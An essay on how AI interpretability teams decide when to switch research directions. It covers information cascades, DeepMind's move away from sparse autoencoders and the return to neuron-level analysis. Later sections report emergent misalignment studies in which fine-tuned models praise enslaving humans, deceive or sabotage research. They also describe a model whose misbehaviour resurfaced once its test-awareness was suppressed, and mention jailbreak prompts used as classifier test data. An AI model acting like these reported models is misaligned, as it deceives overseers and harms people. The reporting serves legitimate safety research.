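Suppose a team of eight can spend the next year on direction A, which has a 20% chance of producing a tool worth 100, or on direction B, which has an 18% chance of producing an equally valuable one. The expected value of A is 20 and that of B is 18, so the team should choose A. Then an experiment on A goes badly, with a result that is 1.3 times as likely if A will fail as if it will succeed. A's chance of success falls from 20% to about 16%. All eight people should now move to B, although their estimate for A has changed by only four percentage points.

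The need for new skills and equipment can keep the team from switching to B. Suppose the team would need three months to learn B's methods and build the tools. If the chance of success is proportional to working time, this delay reduces B's value to 13.5, and the team should stay with A until A's chance of success falls below 13.5%. Switching would then require evidence against A with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, compared with 1.14 if the team could switch without delay.

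When deciding whether to switch to B, the team should ignore the two years it has already spent on A but consider the three months that switching would take. If the team stays with A, an outsider can't easily tell which of these influenced the decision. A student who would have to learn either method from scratch should choose B immediately, so a disappointing result should usually affect newcomers' choices first.

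### How a few choices can move everyone

Researchers also learn from what their colleagues choose. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how learning from others' choices can lead rational people to ignore their own evidence.

Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to leave an old method for a new one. Each starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be better, then runs an experiment that points to the better method 70% of the time. She can see what earlier researchers chose but not what their experiments found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own experiment.

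1. The first researcher's experiment favours the new method, so she switches. Everyone can infer what she found.
2. The second researcher's experiment also favours the new method, and she switches too. If it had favoured the old one, the two results would have cancelled out and she would have stayed, so her choice also reveals what she found.
3. The third researcher infers two results in favour of the new method, which makes the odds (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1. Even if her own experiment favours the old method, the odds fall only to 7:3. She switches whatever she found.
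4. The fourth researcher knows this, so she learns nothing from the third one's choice. She faces the same decision and also switches, as does everyone after her.

Fifty researchers may then have changed what they work on because of two researchers' evidence. With these numbers, the group settles on the worse method about 16% of the time. If 21 researchers had published their experiments and followed the majority, they would have chosen the worse method less than 3% of the time.

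A cascade is easy to break, because everyone can work out how little evidence supports it. If someone published one experiment of the same quality that favoured the old method, the next researcher whose own experiment also favoured that method would stay with it.

Scientists publish much of their evidence, so they should be less prone to cascades than people who see only each other's choices. But they often don't publish failures. When Kantamneni, Engels and their colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, the method that DeepMind's team later gave lower priority, they found surprisingly few published negative results about its practical uses (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

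### Learning from competitors and from visible data

Drug development offers better data on how organisations respond to each other's failures. When a competitor abandons a drug, a company has a reason to continue with its own, since it will face less competition. But the failure may also mean that the company's drug won't work either. Joshua Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, found that the second effect was stronger. Companies became more than twice as likely to end a project after a competitor's failure in the same market and the same area of technology.

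Drug companies reacted most to the failures that were most informative about their own projects, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. It is harder to establish whether they reacted by the right amount, because a company that abandons a drug never runs the trial that would show whether the drug worked. The same problem arises when AI researchers abandon a research direction.

Good data can also lead people to explore less. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues ran an online experiment in which groups searched among projects of unknown value. When everyone could see the value of one fairly good project, people tended to settle for it, and groups were roughly half as likely to find the best one. A promising AI safety result with published code might have a similar effect, although nobody appears to have tested this.

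### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Many of a model's neurons, the basic units of its calculations, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. It instead used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a very long list. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept.

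The method spread quickly. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) gave an early warning. It estimated that replacing the activity at one point in a model with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, replied that this seemed true, but that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality.

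The team then looked for a practical task on which SAEs should do well. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of DeepMind's open models. They compared SAEs with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activity. They trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so do better on unfamiliar requests.

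The opposite happened. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a single latent could not fit the training examples well. One that used about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The test had weaknesses as evidence against SAEs. The linear probe was so close to perfect that an SAE could at best have matched it. SAEs had also helped improve the linear probe by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a flaw the team fixed before the main comparison. Afterwards, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar requests. If this doubt was right, the failure was weaker evidence against SAEs than they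 had expected.

### How much evidence stood behind the decision

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but said that these alone did not justify a change of direction. They also cited disappointing results from other studies, which had tested SAEs for classifying text, removing knowledge from models, steering behaviour and detecting deception. They thought that if SAEs were a great advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they clearly beat simpler methods.

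These studies were not fully independent. Nanda supervised the classification study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which shares two authors with the DeepMind post. Another member of DeepMind's team worked on the study of removing knowledge. Suppose a researcher gave SAEs a 40% chance of transforming interpretability, and thought each of the five disappointing results was 1.5 times as likely if SAEs would not transform it as if they would. She should lower her estimate to 8% if the studies were independent, but only to 23% if together they provided as much evidence as two independent studies.

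Kantamneni and Engels's negative results are more believable because they had hoped for the opposite. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger simple method to compare against. Their final results were more negative than their first report.

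Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disagreed about how much people should change their minds. He had always treated SAEs as a tool for grouping patterns in a model's activity, and thought that even vague interpretability could be useful. He agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of how a model works should revise their views a lot. Marks also thought interpretability was mostly valuable for overseeing a model's thinking when researchers lack examples that isolate the problem. The harmful-request test had plenty of labelled examples, so it is weak evidence about that use.

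The team stopped prioritizing improvements to SAEs but kept them as a tool. It planned to study reasoning models, models trained to deceive, and what changes inside a model during further training.

### From one method to a new way of choosing projects

By December 2025 the team had changed its broader strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now chose problems that seemed important for safety and tried the simplest methods first.

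One example they gave began with a surprising evaluation. Anthropic's tests had found that misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0%. The model was also much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat the simpler technique that Lindsey's team used. (Suppressing this activity could itself have made the model behave worse, but Nanda and colleagues doubted that it had.)

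The team also thought it had learned too slowly from its earlier work. For much of 2024, it had measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed a model's activity using only a few latents. Months of improving scores gave almost no evidence about whether SAEs would be useful. The team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and to drop it if there is no sign that it is.

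One reader objected that nobody can predict the practical value of the most important scientific breakthroughs, and that a focus on near-term impact steers people away from them. Another critic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety, thought the outcome had been foreseeable. Most claims of foresight lack a dated record like that list. The same critic thanked Nanda for explaining the change and observed that "most people pivot quietly". When people don't explain why they changed direction, others see the choice but not the evidence behind it, as in an information cascade.

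### The return to neurons

Researchers elsewhere went back to neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs, so explaining a model's behaviour need not take more neurons than SAE latents.

In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the gap does not measure how much the evidence has changed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis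 and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job.

Cammarata also argues that the field abandoned neurons because it misread its evidence. The best-known example of a network scattering a concept across unrelated neurons was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted it, and knows of no other published example.

The case against neurons did not depend on one circuit, although this sounds like a cascade. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three separate objections and cites a dozen papers. However, much of the earlier work described neurons only by what made them fire. Shone and Dunlap, who did this research in an Anthropic fellowship programme, also looked at what each neuron added to a model's output. One neuron fired both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and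 for John the Gospel writer. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron added the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If many of the earlier papers shared a misleading method, the dozen amounted to far fewer than twelve independent tests.

The new evidence also has limits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons were sparse, easy to describe and predictable. When they kept only the strongest 8% or so of the neurons in the parts of a model processing each token (a word or part of a word), the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that this figure came from one model, and tested 23 others. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons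 needed to keep the rise in error within the same limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Larger models therefore look easier to understand when measured by the share of neurons needed, but harder when measured by the number.

Neurons have not yet proved much better than SAEs in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's team had found much the same about SAEs. Unlike SAEs, though, neurons can be used without training a second network.

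These findings support the DeepMind team's doubts about SAEs, and the team may have been right to move away from them. But the findings also challenge its pessimism about reverse-engineering. If networks are as legible as Cammarata thinks, the team may have been wrong to give up that goal.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire and that Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research. Other researchers might treat this interest as a sign that the work is sound, without knowing what evidence the interest was based on.

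### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their results, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on how models think.

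Lindsey emphasises that such work is needed more than before. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more misbehaviour. Anthropic also needed to explain why its models had broken into real systems. These changes make direction B more valuable in the expected-value comparison, and could justify a switch even if direction A were as likely to succeed as before. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that reverse-engineering had failed.

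DeepMind and Anthropic both favor near-term work, but their views are not independent. Anthropic's Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's 2025 post, which presents his team's research as an example to learn from. The two teams also watched the same models improve.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which reported an effect they had found by accident. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi leaders. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

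Betley and colleagues also ran comparisons to find the cause. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had given a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

Before publication, other researchers rated how surprising they would find each result on a long list that mixed the real results with invented ones. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. Because they didn't know which results were real, hindsight could not affect their answers. But they gave ratings instead of probabilities, so nobody can calculate the surprise in bits or how far the finding should have changed their beliefs.

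Many researchers were alarmed that training a model only to write bad code could also make it malicious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would not have predicted the result, thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If bad qualities are linked inside models, good qualities may be too, and training one may strengthen the others.

Follow-up work came quickly. In June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. The effect appeared even in a model that was tiny by current standards, with only half a billion parameters. In November, Anthropic researchers found a related effect in more realistic conditions. When a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, it also became more willing to deceive people and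 sabotage research.

OpenAI used SAEs to investigate the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It found a latent associated with morally dubious characters that became more active after the harmful training. Increasing the latent's activity made a model misbehave, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. The paper came out three months after DeepMind's decision but did not contradict the reasons for it, because Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring mysterious behaviour.

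The rush to study emergent misalignment had stronger evidence behind it than the move away from SAEs. Several organisations reproduced the effect with different models and training data, and researchers could check it on small models with little compute. These replications showed that the effect was real, but not how many people should study it. The first few researchers on a new topic can usually learn more than the next fifty. Nanda and colleagues recommend looking for neglected discoveries, and warn that once a finding has gone viral, "a lot of other people will have the same idea".

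### Who stayed with reverse-engineering

The field as a whole did not follow DeepMind's team. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse engineering, though not all of them use SAEs. The review lists the team's December post among its critiques. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that the company was still using related methods in November 2025. In October 2025, Goodfire described using SAEs to detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. Nanda and colleagues accepted this as a partial exception to their conclusion, although SAEs did worse than the alternative on English-only data.

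The later work on neurons came from people outside DeepMind's team, which suggests it helped that researchers at several organisations were trying different approaches. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, still doesn't expect one method to replace the others. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks different parts of a model will need different tools.

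### Switching fast or keeping a varied portfolio

When time is short, a team is better off trying several directions briefly than committing to one for a year. If each direction has a 10% chance of being worth pursuing, a team that picks one and stays with it all year has a 10% chance of having chosen well. If it instead spends two weeks on each of eight directions, and two weeks is enough to recognise a good direction 70% of the time, it has a 44% chance of finding at least one, with 36 weeks left to work on it.

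But some good ideas look unpromising for months. If a good direction showed promise in a two-week trial only 10% of the time, the team's chance of finding one would fall to 8%, and it would do slightly better to pick one direction and stick with it. Nanda and colleagues accept that some research needs longer trials, and they disagree among themselves about how much open-ended work to do. They suggest more short trials because they think researchers more often persist too long than give up too early.

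Switching also takes a larger share of the available time when the deadline is short. Three months of retraining is a quarter of a one-year project but only a twelfth of a three-year one. If AI agents speed up research, though, some long projects may still finish in time. Cammarata hopes to use agents to run experiments on neurons at a scale people could not manage.

A field can also divide its work between directions in a way that one researcher cannot. After the disappointing experiment in the earlier example, A has a 16% chance of success and B has 18%, so each member of the team would prefer B. Suppose that half the team would have a 12% chance on A and the other half a 13% chance on B. If the two directions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%, compared with 18% if everyone works on B. Splitting the team helps only if the first few people on a project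 contribute more than later ones. If the chance of success were proportional to the number of people, splitting the team would give only 16%.

Researchers who keep working on an unpopular direction also produce evidence that others can use. The neuron results could have come years later if nobody had re-examined a question that most of the field considered settled. A funder could pay a few researchers to do this, as long as they publish their failures too.

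DeepMind's team said it might return to SAEs if it found an especially important and tractable project, or if others solved some of the method's main problems. It did not say how likely it thought this was. A team that abandons a direction could record how likely it thinks the direction is to produce a useful tool within two years, and what result would persuade it to return. If researchers who kept working on it then succeeded, the team would know how far off its estimate had been.
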